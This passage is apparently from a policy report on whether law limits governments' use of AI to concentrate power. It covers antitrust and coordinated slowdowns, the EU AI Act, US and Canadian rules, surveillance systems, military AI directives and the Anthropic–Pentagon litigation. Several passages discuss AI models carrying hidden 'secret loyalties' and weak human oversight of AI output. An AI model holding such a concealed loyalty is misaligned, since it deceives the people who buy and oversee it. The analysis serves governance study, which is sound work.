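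The hardest case is a government working with a leading company. Technology companies already argue that they are too important to national security for antitrust enforcement. According to PYMNTS, Slater rejected this argument and called it almost a request for a de facto exemption. In a speech that Mintz (2025) summarises, she also warned against tolerating monopolies in the name of national security. But that was one official's choice, and the president appoints the head of the antitrust division. A president could leave a friendly company alone and threaten an uncooperative one with investigation.

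The executive can also grant companies some formal protection. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and participants can cite such an agreement as a defence against antitrust claims. One of the statute's safeguards requires the attorney general to find that no less anticompetitive method would work, but the attorney general also serves the president. State governments and private parties can bring their own antitrust cases, which makes enforcement less dependent on federal officials, but they would face the same defence and would still have to show harm to competition.

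### Does more competition make AI less safe?

Competition could reduce the concentration of power but increase other dangers. If several companies are close to the frontier, each may cut safety tests short for fear that a rival will release its model first. Antitrust law makes this worse if it stops them from agreeing to slow down.

The companies' staff share this concern. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, but Sam Altman of OpenAI saw no need to wait for one.

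Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. They argue that the four companies made an illegal agreement that would give customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to any company slowing down on its own.

Officials and campaigners have been suspicious of the companies' motives. Senator Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The Trump administration called the companies' request for broad protection "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse" and propose structured safety talks instead.

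Caution is justified because an agreement on the pace of AI development could let a few executives decide when everyone else gets better models, and could protect their companies from new competitors. It could also reduce the risk of power concentration by stopping the leading company from getting further ahead. The effect would depend on the agreement's terms and on who supervised it.

Existing law leaves companies little room to agree among themselves to slow AI development, even if their motives are sincere. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, claiming that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this ruling as a reason not to weigh safety benefits against lost competition.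 Most of the experts oppose an exemption from antitrust law, but many want official guidance on what companies may do.

Companies have more freedom to cooperate on research. They could share ways of detecting secret loyalties, for instance, without agreeing to delay or restrict any product. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law allows more collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The department and the FTC are also updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

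The EU's competition chief has argued that competition reduces AI risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). That may be true of risks that customers can see, since they can leave an unsafe supplier, but competition is less likely to reward a company for preventing a disaster that would mostly hurt people other than its customers. A safety law that binds every frontier developer would better address the fear of racing. If all developers had to pass the same tests before using or releasing a model, none would gain by skipping them, and they would not need a private agreement to slow down. Congress would have to pass such a law, and it would need a regulator that couldn't favour one company. Until then, antitrust law lets each company slow down on its own, but a less careful rival might then take the lead.

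## Do rules on civilian government use of AI limit those in power?

Competition law hardly constrains the state, but many governments have rules on how their own civilian agencies may use AI. These rules mostly protect individuals from unfair decisions, and they sometimes work well. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes how Amsterdam built a system called SlimmeCheck to flag possibly fraudulent welfare applications. During testing, its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens or who had non-Western nationalities. The city dropped it after a series of audits.

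A leader who uses AI to gain power has a strong reason to keep using it, unlike Amsterdam's officials, who had no strong reason to keep a faulty fraud detector. A rule would therefore have to work against the leader's wishes. Whether it could depends partly on whether it binds the head of government, whether the executive can waive it, and whether an independent body enforces it.

### How the rules work

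Most of these rules combine inventories, impact assessments and human review. An inventory, usually public, lists the AI systems an agency uses. Before an agency starts using a system, it writes an impact assessment that describes the system's purpose, the people it could harm and how the agency will protect them. Human review means a person checks the system's output or reconsiders a decision on appeal. Some rules also ban particular uses, and many let an official grant waivers.

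Human review is the most relevant of these tools, because it could preserve some of the check that comes from leaders needing people's cooperation. A caseworker who has to approve each decision can refuse an illegal one. But the reviewer needs time to think and protection from dismissal. Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports that Israeli analysts spent only about 20 seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, a military AI system, and mainly checked that the person was male. A civilian reviewer with hundreds of cases a day might be no more careful.

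### The EU's bans

The AI Act's rules for users of AI apply to public authorities as well as companies, so they cover a prime minister's office. The strictest are the bans in Article 5. The original eight have applied since February 2025, and several would hinder an aspiring autocrat. They forbid a government to:

- score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did;
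- predict that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits;
- infer individuals' political opinions, religion or trade union membership from biometric data, such as images of their faces;
- build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV.

Each ban is narrow, so a ministry banned from inferring political opinions from faces might still infer them from social media posts, although data protection law would limit this.

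Article 5 also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks or threats to life, and locating suspects in serious crimes. Even then, a national law must allow it and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. Few other rules on government AI require permission from someone outside the executive.

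In March 2025, Hungary's parliament tested the limits of this ban by passing a law that allowed the authorities to prohibit Budapest Pride and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Campaigners argued that this would violate the AI Act. But the ban covers only live identification. If the police wait long enough before comparing footage with a database, the Act's weaker rules for high-risk systems apply instead.

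The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July, added two bans to the AI Act. They cover AI that creates sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that creates child sexual abuse material, and they took effect on 2 December 2026. The bans address serious harms, but they don't limit how governments use power.

### High-risk systems and the security exemption

The Act allows other sensitive uses but attaches conditions. Its list of high-risk systems includes many tools for policing, border control and welfare, such as AI that assesses evidence in a criminal investigation. It also includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, and AI intended to influence how people vote. The rules on courts could matter for power concentration, since a government that gave every judge the same biased AI research assistant could influence rulings without replacing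 any judges.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Agencies that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority, but the overseers don't have to be independent of the agency's leaders. Agencies must also register the systems in an EU database, but the entries for police and border control are not public.

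Under Article 27, most public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it might harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a supervisory authority of the results, but they don't need its approval, so they can use the system even if they have described a serious risk.

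The Omnibus postponed these high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which include most of the tools that governments use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. Until late 2027, the bans in Article 5 will be the Act's main limits on public bodies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus gives the European AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

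A prime minister can't waive the Act, but a supervisory authority can let an agency use a high-risk system before it has passed the required checks, for exceptional reasons such as public security. In an emergency, the police can start using one before asking for permission. If the authority then refuses, the police must stop and discard the results.

Governments can avoid the Act more simply through Article 2(3), which excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not who runs it, so it can cover an ordinary police force or a private contractor. A leader who wanted to monitor opponents would probably call them a security threat. There is some protection in limiting the exclusion to systems used exclusively for these purposes, because a system that also handles routine crime stays within the Act. The EU's Court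 of Justice ruled in 2020 that governments can't escape EU privacy law just by invoking national security, but that law had no exclusion as explicit as this one.

Enforcement is stronger here than under the other rules discussed below. The Act requires national supervisors to act independently, and for policing, borders and justice they must be data protection authorities or bodies with similar guarantees of independence. The European Commission can also take a government to the Court of Justice. However, each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. A leader who already controls the country's courts and regulators may also be willing to wait years for the Court's ruling.

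### The American memoranda

In the United States, the president's own staff writes the main rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Both appear to remain in force.

M-25-21, titled OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies its main safeguards to "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, and several are ones that an autocrat would value:

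- limiting the reach of protected speech;
- monitoring social media for law enforcement;
- tracking private vehicles over time;
- deciding whom the government hires, promotes or dismisses.

For each high-impact use, the agency has to test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. People must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the impact assessment. Agencies had a year to comply and were then supposed to stop using any system that did not meet the requirements.

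The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system by determining in writing that the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still justified, and the agency normally publishes a summary. Reporting and publication make waivers easier to notice, but a president who wanted to use a system could make it critical to an agency's operations by giving it important work.

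The chief AI officers who grant waivers also have a conflict of interest. MeriTalk quotes a government fact sheet that redefines them as "change agents and AI advocates". An official whose job is to spread AI through an agency may be reluctant to delay it. The agency head, usually a presidential appointee, chooses the officer. OMB carried the waiver process over from President Biden's rules, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

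Memorandum M-25-21 defines "agency" to include the Executive Office of the President, so White House staff have to follow it, but the president personally is not an agency. The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from the safeguards for high-impact AI. It states that it creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by an agency could not sue just because the agency skipped an assessment. Congress, inspectors general and government auditors can investigate, but the memorandum gives none of them the power to stop a system.

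A president can also have OMB replace the rules, as in 2025, when M-25-21 replaced Biden's version. But statutes require OMB to issue guidance and most agencies to keep inventories, so abolishing the inventories would take an act of Congress. No statute spells out the testing, human review and waiver rules in similar detail.

Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that M-25-22 instructs agencies on acquiring AI. Procurement is when a government could most easily refuse or demand AI with a singular loyalty. M-25-21 advises agencies to keep testing the AI they buy, record where its training data came from and avoid dependence on one supplier. That advice could make a company's secret loyalty easier to find, but neither memorandum requires buyers to check whom a model obeys.

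Presidents can already influence how the government's AI behaves without a vote in Congress. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Those standards do not require personal loyalty to the president, but a future president could use the same kind of order to ask suppliers for something closer to that.

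### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019, before most other rules of this kind. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels according to how serious and lasting its effects could be. It must then publish the result. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision.

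A system at the highest level also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. This is sensible for ordinary purposes because it makes senior politicians responsible for the riskiest systems, but it offers no protection against those politicians. The Treasury Board issued the directive and can amend it, and the prime minister chooses the Board's members. No independent regulator enforces the directive, although people can ask the courts to review decisions that affect them. The directive's original text also excluded national security systems.

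### A treaty that mentions the separation of powers

Of these texts, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024, comes closest to a rule against AI-enabled power concentration by governments. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Article 5 requires each party to have measures that seek to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including "the principle of the separation of powers" and judicial independence (Council of Europe, 2024).

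This wording fits power concentration much better than that of AI laws that measure harm by deaths and financial losses. It covers harm to institutions even if no individual suffers an unfair decision. The treaty also applies directly to public authorities, and its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) suggests that parties consider risks to "effective oversight of the executive branch". A government that automated its ministries with AI loyal to the president would find it hard to argue that this posed no such risk. Article 16 also requires parties to assess whether to ban uses of AI that they consider incompatible with democracy.

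Governments have a lot of freedom in how they carry this out, though. They must "adopt or maintain" measures, and the explanatory report confirms that existing laws may be enough. Measures can even be non-binding guidance. A government could claim that it had already complied by citing its constitution and treason laws, which depend heavily on officials refusing illegal orders.

The treaty's security exemption is narrower than the EU's in one respect. Parties don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions and processes. The treaty still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. On paper, a leader could not use national security to justify using AI to shut down a parliament. But the treaty does not cover national defence, so a leader might have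 the army do it instead.

The treaty does not yet bind anyone. On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record, listed the EU and 20 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, as signatories. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. Even if four suitable countries ratified it in December 2026, it could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

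The treaty would have few means of enforcement after that. Each country must set up an independent oversight body with enough powers and resources, which would be a real improvement where none exists. Within two years of joining, countries must also report on what they have done. But the parties settle disputes by negotiation, and their joint conference can only make recommendations. The treaty creates no court or penalties, and a government can leave with three to four months' notice. People in the Council's member states can still take human rights complaints to the European Court of Human Rights under a different treaty, but a threat to the separation of powers may have no individual victim to bring a case.

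### Surveillance without a single owner

All these rules assume that an identifiable agency is responsible for a system. But a government may draw on data from many organisations without owning any of the equipment. Sania and colleagues traced six systems in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia from their conception to their current state. They used public sources such as procurement notices, audits and investigative journalism.

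Some civilian government AI systems are highly centralised. Sfera, a facial recognition system in the Moscow metro, began as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022 it had helped police detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Police have also used it to arrest past protesters before public holidays, when they might have protested again. Russia's law on biometric data did not prevent this because it exempts security and law enforcement. Sfera went from a civilian service to a tool for political control without very advanced AI.

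Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras are the opposite case. This private American company serves police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations in more than 6,000 cities. The customers own the data their cameras collect, and many have no legal training and face little oversight. Local police and private customers have informally shared data with federal agencies, letting those agencies get around state laws and limits in federal contracts. Officers must record why they search the database, but investigations have found their explanations are often too vague to audit. Flock can't detect abuse by its users.

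Such a network can fall outside the federal memorandum, so a president could benefit from thousands of cameras without a federal contract for any of them. The memorandum presumes that tracking private vehicles is high-impact, but it covers only AI that is developed, used or acquired by an agency or on its behalf. A federal agent who asked a friendly local officer to run a search might argue that the agency had not used the system. The local officer isn't subject to the memorandum, and the homeowners' association that owns the camera may never learn of the search.

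Fragmentation also has advantages. Cities can cancel their own contracts, as several did in 2025, and nobody can redirect the whole network with a single order. The study can't establish whether fragmented systems are more or less dangerous than central ones, because Sania and colleagues chose six systems with enough public information in English and looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving features that prevent them to later research. But the Flock case shows that decentralised ownership is not enough to prevent a government from gaining access to surveillance.

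### The rules compared

| Rule | Does it bind the head of government? | Can the executive waive it? | Does an independent body enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, when using AI in an official role | Not directly, but it can claim the national security exemption | Yes: national supervisors and courts, though fines on public bodies are optional |
| US memoranda | They bind the White House staff but not the president personally | Yes: agency officials grant waivers and OMB can rewrite the rules | No |
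| Canada's directive | It binds departments, not the prime minister personally | Yes: ministers can amend it | No, though courts can review individual decisions |
| Council of Europe convention | It would bind the state, including its leaders | No general waiver, but wide discretion, a security exemption and a right to leave | It requires independent national bodies but creates no international court |

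The EU AI Act does best on this test, mainly because the executive of a member state can't repeal it alone. That advantage comes more from the EU's structure than from anything specific to AI. The convention covers the most relevant subject matter but has the weakest legal force.

### A fair bureaucracy that serves one person

Even a rule that passed all three tests might not prevent power concentration, because most of these rules concern how the government treats individuals. Suppose a president replaces most staff in the tax agency, the permit offices and the personnel department with AI that follows the president's wishes wherever the law leaves a choice. The agencies list every system in a public inventory. The impact assessments show no racial bias and fewer errors than the human staff made. Each decision comes with reasons, and anyone can appeal to a human. The government could comply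 with every safeguard in the American memoranda, and with most of the EU's, while the president gained far more control over the state.

For instance, no tax agency can audit everyone, so an AI that chooses whom to audit might start with charities that support the opposition and find real mistakes in their accounts. The charities would lose any appeal because they did owe the money. The people handling appeals would see one correct decision at a time and might never notice that the president's allies had made the same mistakes without being audited.

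Some versions of this scheme would be illegal. The First Amendment generally forbids the American government to punish people for their political views, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on political opinion. The system's logs might make such discrimination easier to prove than if thousands of officials had made the decisions separately. But someone outside the executive would need access to the logs, and a careful government could use criteria that looked neutral but still selected its critics.

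Individual decisions also wouldn't show that an agency had lost the tax inspectors who might have leaked a list of the president's enemies or refused to act on it. An impact assessment could record how many of these inspectors remain and test whether the AI would refuse to act on the same list. M-25-21 leaves some room for these checks, because it counts the "lawfulness" of AI-assisted decisions among the risks. But it doesn't require either check, and the officials who would carry them out work for the agency whose leaders might have supplied the list.

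## What limits the use of AI by armed forces and intelligence agencies?

Most AI laws exempt armed forces and intelligence agencies, the institutions best equipped to seize power or help someone keep it. They still have to obey the law of war, criminal law and the constitution. But most of the rules specific to military and intelligence AI are policies that the executive wrote for itself and can change without the legislature's approval.

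### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human action. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them.

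The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the directive at any time. Congress requires the secretary to report any change within 30 days but does not have to approve it. The directive also does not cover cyber operations, or AI that only plans missions or chooses whom to watch.

The directive is meant to prevent accidents and unintended attacks, and it does little about power concentration. One loyal commander could direct ten thousand drones and still comply with it. Yoon's self-coup failed because it needed many people, and the directive sets no minimum number of people who must be involved. The American military has similarly said that humans make the final decisions when it uses AI tools in the war with Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That may well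 be true, but it would also be true if all those humans answered to one person and none had time to refuse.

### The 2024 framework and older limits at home

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, with a framework that listed prohibited uses. Agencies could not use AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights;
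- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- infer people's religion or political identity from biometric data alone;
- take humans out of steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The first three address methods an autocrat would want, although "solely" and "unlawfully" leave much open to interpretation. Other high-impact uses required testing and human oversight, but an agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements.

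It is unclear whether the framework still applies. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it and told officials to review everything done under that order, but the revocation didn't mention the framework. A president can withdraw such a memorandum without anyone else's approval or a public announcement.

Older statutes are harder to remove because only Congress can change them. The Posse Comitatus Act generally makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce domestic law, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) generally requires a court order to wiretap people in the United States for intelligence purposes. However, the Insurrection Act lets the president send in troops to suppress a rebellion or enforce federal law, largely on the president's judgement. FISA also doesn't stop agencies from buying location records and other personal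 data from brokers. AI makes it practical to combine these records into profiles of everyone in a city, which once would have taken far too many analysts. Much other intelligence collection falls under an executive order that the president can amend.

### The British comparison

Britain's rules on weapons are about as easy to change as America's, but its rules on surveillance include an outside check. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A more detailed 2024 directive sets out how the armed forces should test and approve AI. Ministers can rewrite both without a vote in Parliament.

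Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who wants to authorise an intelligence agency to intercept communications also needs the approval of an independent commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge. In urgent cases interception can start first, but the commissioner must approve or refuse it within three working days. A government with a large majority could change the Act, though it would have to do so in public. The Act has no specific rules on AI, so a commissioner might approve lawful access to data without considering how much more an agency could learn from it with AI.

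Neither country's published rules appear to require military AI to refuse illegal orders, and neither requires a specific test for secret loyalties.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

Because there are so few binding rules, a supplier's terms of use may be the strictest limit on a military AI system. A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how well such terms hold up. The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

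American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company had a top-secret clearance and, from July 2025, a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, made similar wording compulsory in its AI contracts on 9 January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help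 the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

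### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and argued that such decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument, especially when the concern is power concentration. A company leader who could decide which military operations went ahead would hold some of the state's power without any of its accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

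Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, claimed that its leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

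The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a future version of Claude to reflect the company's moral and political views. That would be close to a secret loyalty, and governments are right to worry about it. But any AI supplier could do the same, and removing one company's published restrictions doesn't make hidden ones easier to find.

The argument from democracy is strongest against a company that tries to approve individual operations, and less strong against one that publishes its conditions before the sale, since the government can buy elsewhere. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage restrictions, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation in question. "Lawful" is also a weak limit on a leader whose own lawyers decide what it means, at least until a court disagrees; President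 Yoon, for example, claimed that his declaration of martial law was lawful.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
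| Decision | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2-1, 25 September 2026 |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Result | Set aside the designation and the wider bans | The exclusion remains in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after the president and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The government had since retreated from its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company an unacceptable threat. Lin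 concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic.

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. In September, two of the three judges ruled that the 2018 law doesn't require bad intent. They accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble, but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the Pentagon would eventually need new versions.

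Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, agrees in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign espionage into a way of coercing contractors. Its members have an interest in a narrower reading of the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described different threats.

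The rulings differ in large part because they applied different laws. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and that question matters most for power concentration. If a government can exclude a supplier for criticizing it publicly, other suppliers will learn to keep quiet about what officials ask them to build.

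On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic claims that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who urged the court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

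The litigation is about whether a supplier can refuse the government without punishment, so even a complete victory would not give Anthropic a right to limit what the military does. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made the same point in May, saying the government can decline to buy Claude if the model doesn't meet its needs.

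### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI also accepted use for all lawful purposes, and its published clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after a review, so the clause restricts the Pentagon much less than Anthropic's prohibition would have.

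In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but he runs OpenAI's main rival and is not a neutral judge. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in their personal capacities, but their employers' contracts matter more. Hegseth's January instruction covers every new Pentagon contract for AI services, so other suppliers have presumably had to accept the same wording.

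### Bills that would write limits into law

The dispute gave Congress a reason to act. The AI Guardrails Act, a Senate bill, would stop the Defense Department from using AI to monitor people in the United States without a legal basis specific to the individual, and would require human supervision of autonomous weapons. Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* notes that the bill allows time-limited waivers and has gaps in its rules on testing and transparency.

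Similar limits have a better chance of becoming law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version for the 2027 fiscal year that would give commanders "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The bill would bar the military from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also bar the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

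The ban on domestic monitoring would be the most useful of these limits against an aspiring autocrat, and it resembles one of Anthropic's two restrictions. The provisions on weapons are more permissive. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the bill largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The phrase about human judgement comes from Directive 3000.09. Making it law would stop a secretary from deleting it but would not make it clearer. An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal calls such a law necessary but insufficient, because without ways to hold people accountable it might preserve only the appearance of human control.

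The bill's prospects in June were uncertain. The Senate committee had approved it by 18 votes to 9 and the House committee had approved a separate version by 44 to 12, but MeriTalk explains that both chambers still had to pass their bills and agree on a single text for the president to sign. President Trump would then have to accept limits on his own department or veto the whole defence budget plan. Limits on military AI can easily pass or fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin, for example, voted against the bill in committee over its cost and the war in Iran, even though her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) lists the "first-ever guardrails" on the Pentagon's use of AI among her achievements.

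### What contracts can do in place of law

A contract can limit how AI is used long before a legislature does, and it can cover classified work that few outsiders see. Anthropic's two restrictions were in place for about two years, during which the military used Claude and praised it. When the Pentagon wanted them removed, the company's refusal made public the department's demand that suppliers set no restrictions beyond the law.

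But Anthropic could not enforce its terms. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. If officials had secretly used Claude to monitor Americans, the company would probably have found out only from a contractor or a whistleblower. Members of the public could not have sued over a breach either, because they were not party to the contract.

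A government can also replace a supplier that refuses, as OpenAI's deal showed. A restriction would hold only if every capable supplier insisted on it, and competitors that agreed to do so could face an antitrust claim for a joint refusal to deal. Insisting alone is expensive, and a company with fewer private customers than Anthropic might have given in. Anthropic estimated that the original measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

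Contracts offer the least protection when the government and the company want the same thing. A president and a chief executive who agreed to remove a restriction could do so quickly and without telling anyone. A statute would bind them both, whoever the supplier was, until Congress repealed it.

Suppliers could instead sell law-following AI, meaning models built to refuse unlawful orders, which would work even if the company never saw how the military used it. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, a supplier that shapes its model to refuse what the Pentagon wants may be a supply-chain risk, even if its motives are good. Although the Pentagon asks only for lawful uses, it might not want a company's model to judge which orders are lawful. Unless a higher court or Congress narrows the law, a company that sells law-following AI to the military risks exclusion if its model refuses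 an order that the secretary considers lawful.

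## Can governments legislate against a risk they themselves pose?

Congress could pass a law to protect suppliers whose AI refuses unlawful orders, but the president who gives the orders could veto it. Any law against AI-enabled power concentration by governments faces a similar problem, because the politicians who write it and the officials who enforce it are among the people it has to restrain. Such a law requires self-binding, in which a government or legislature places enforceable limits on its own power.

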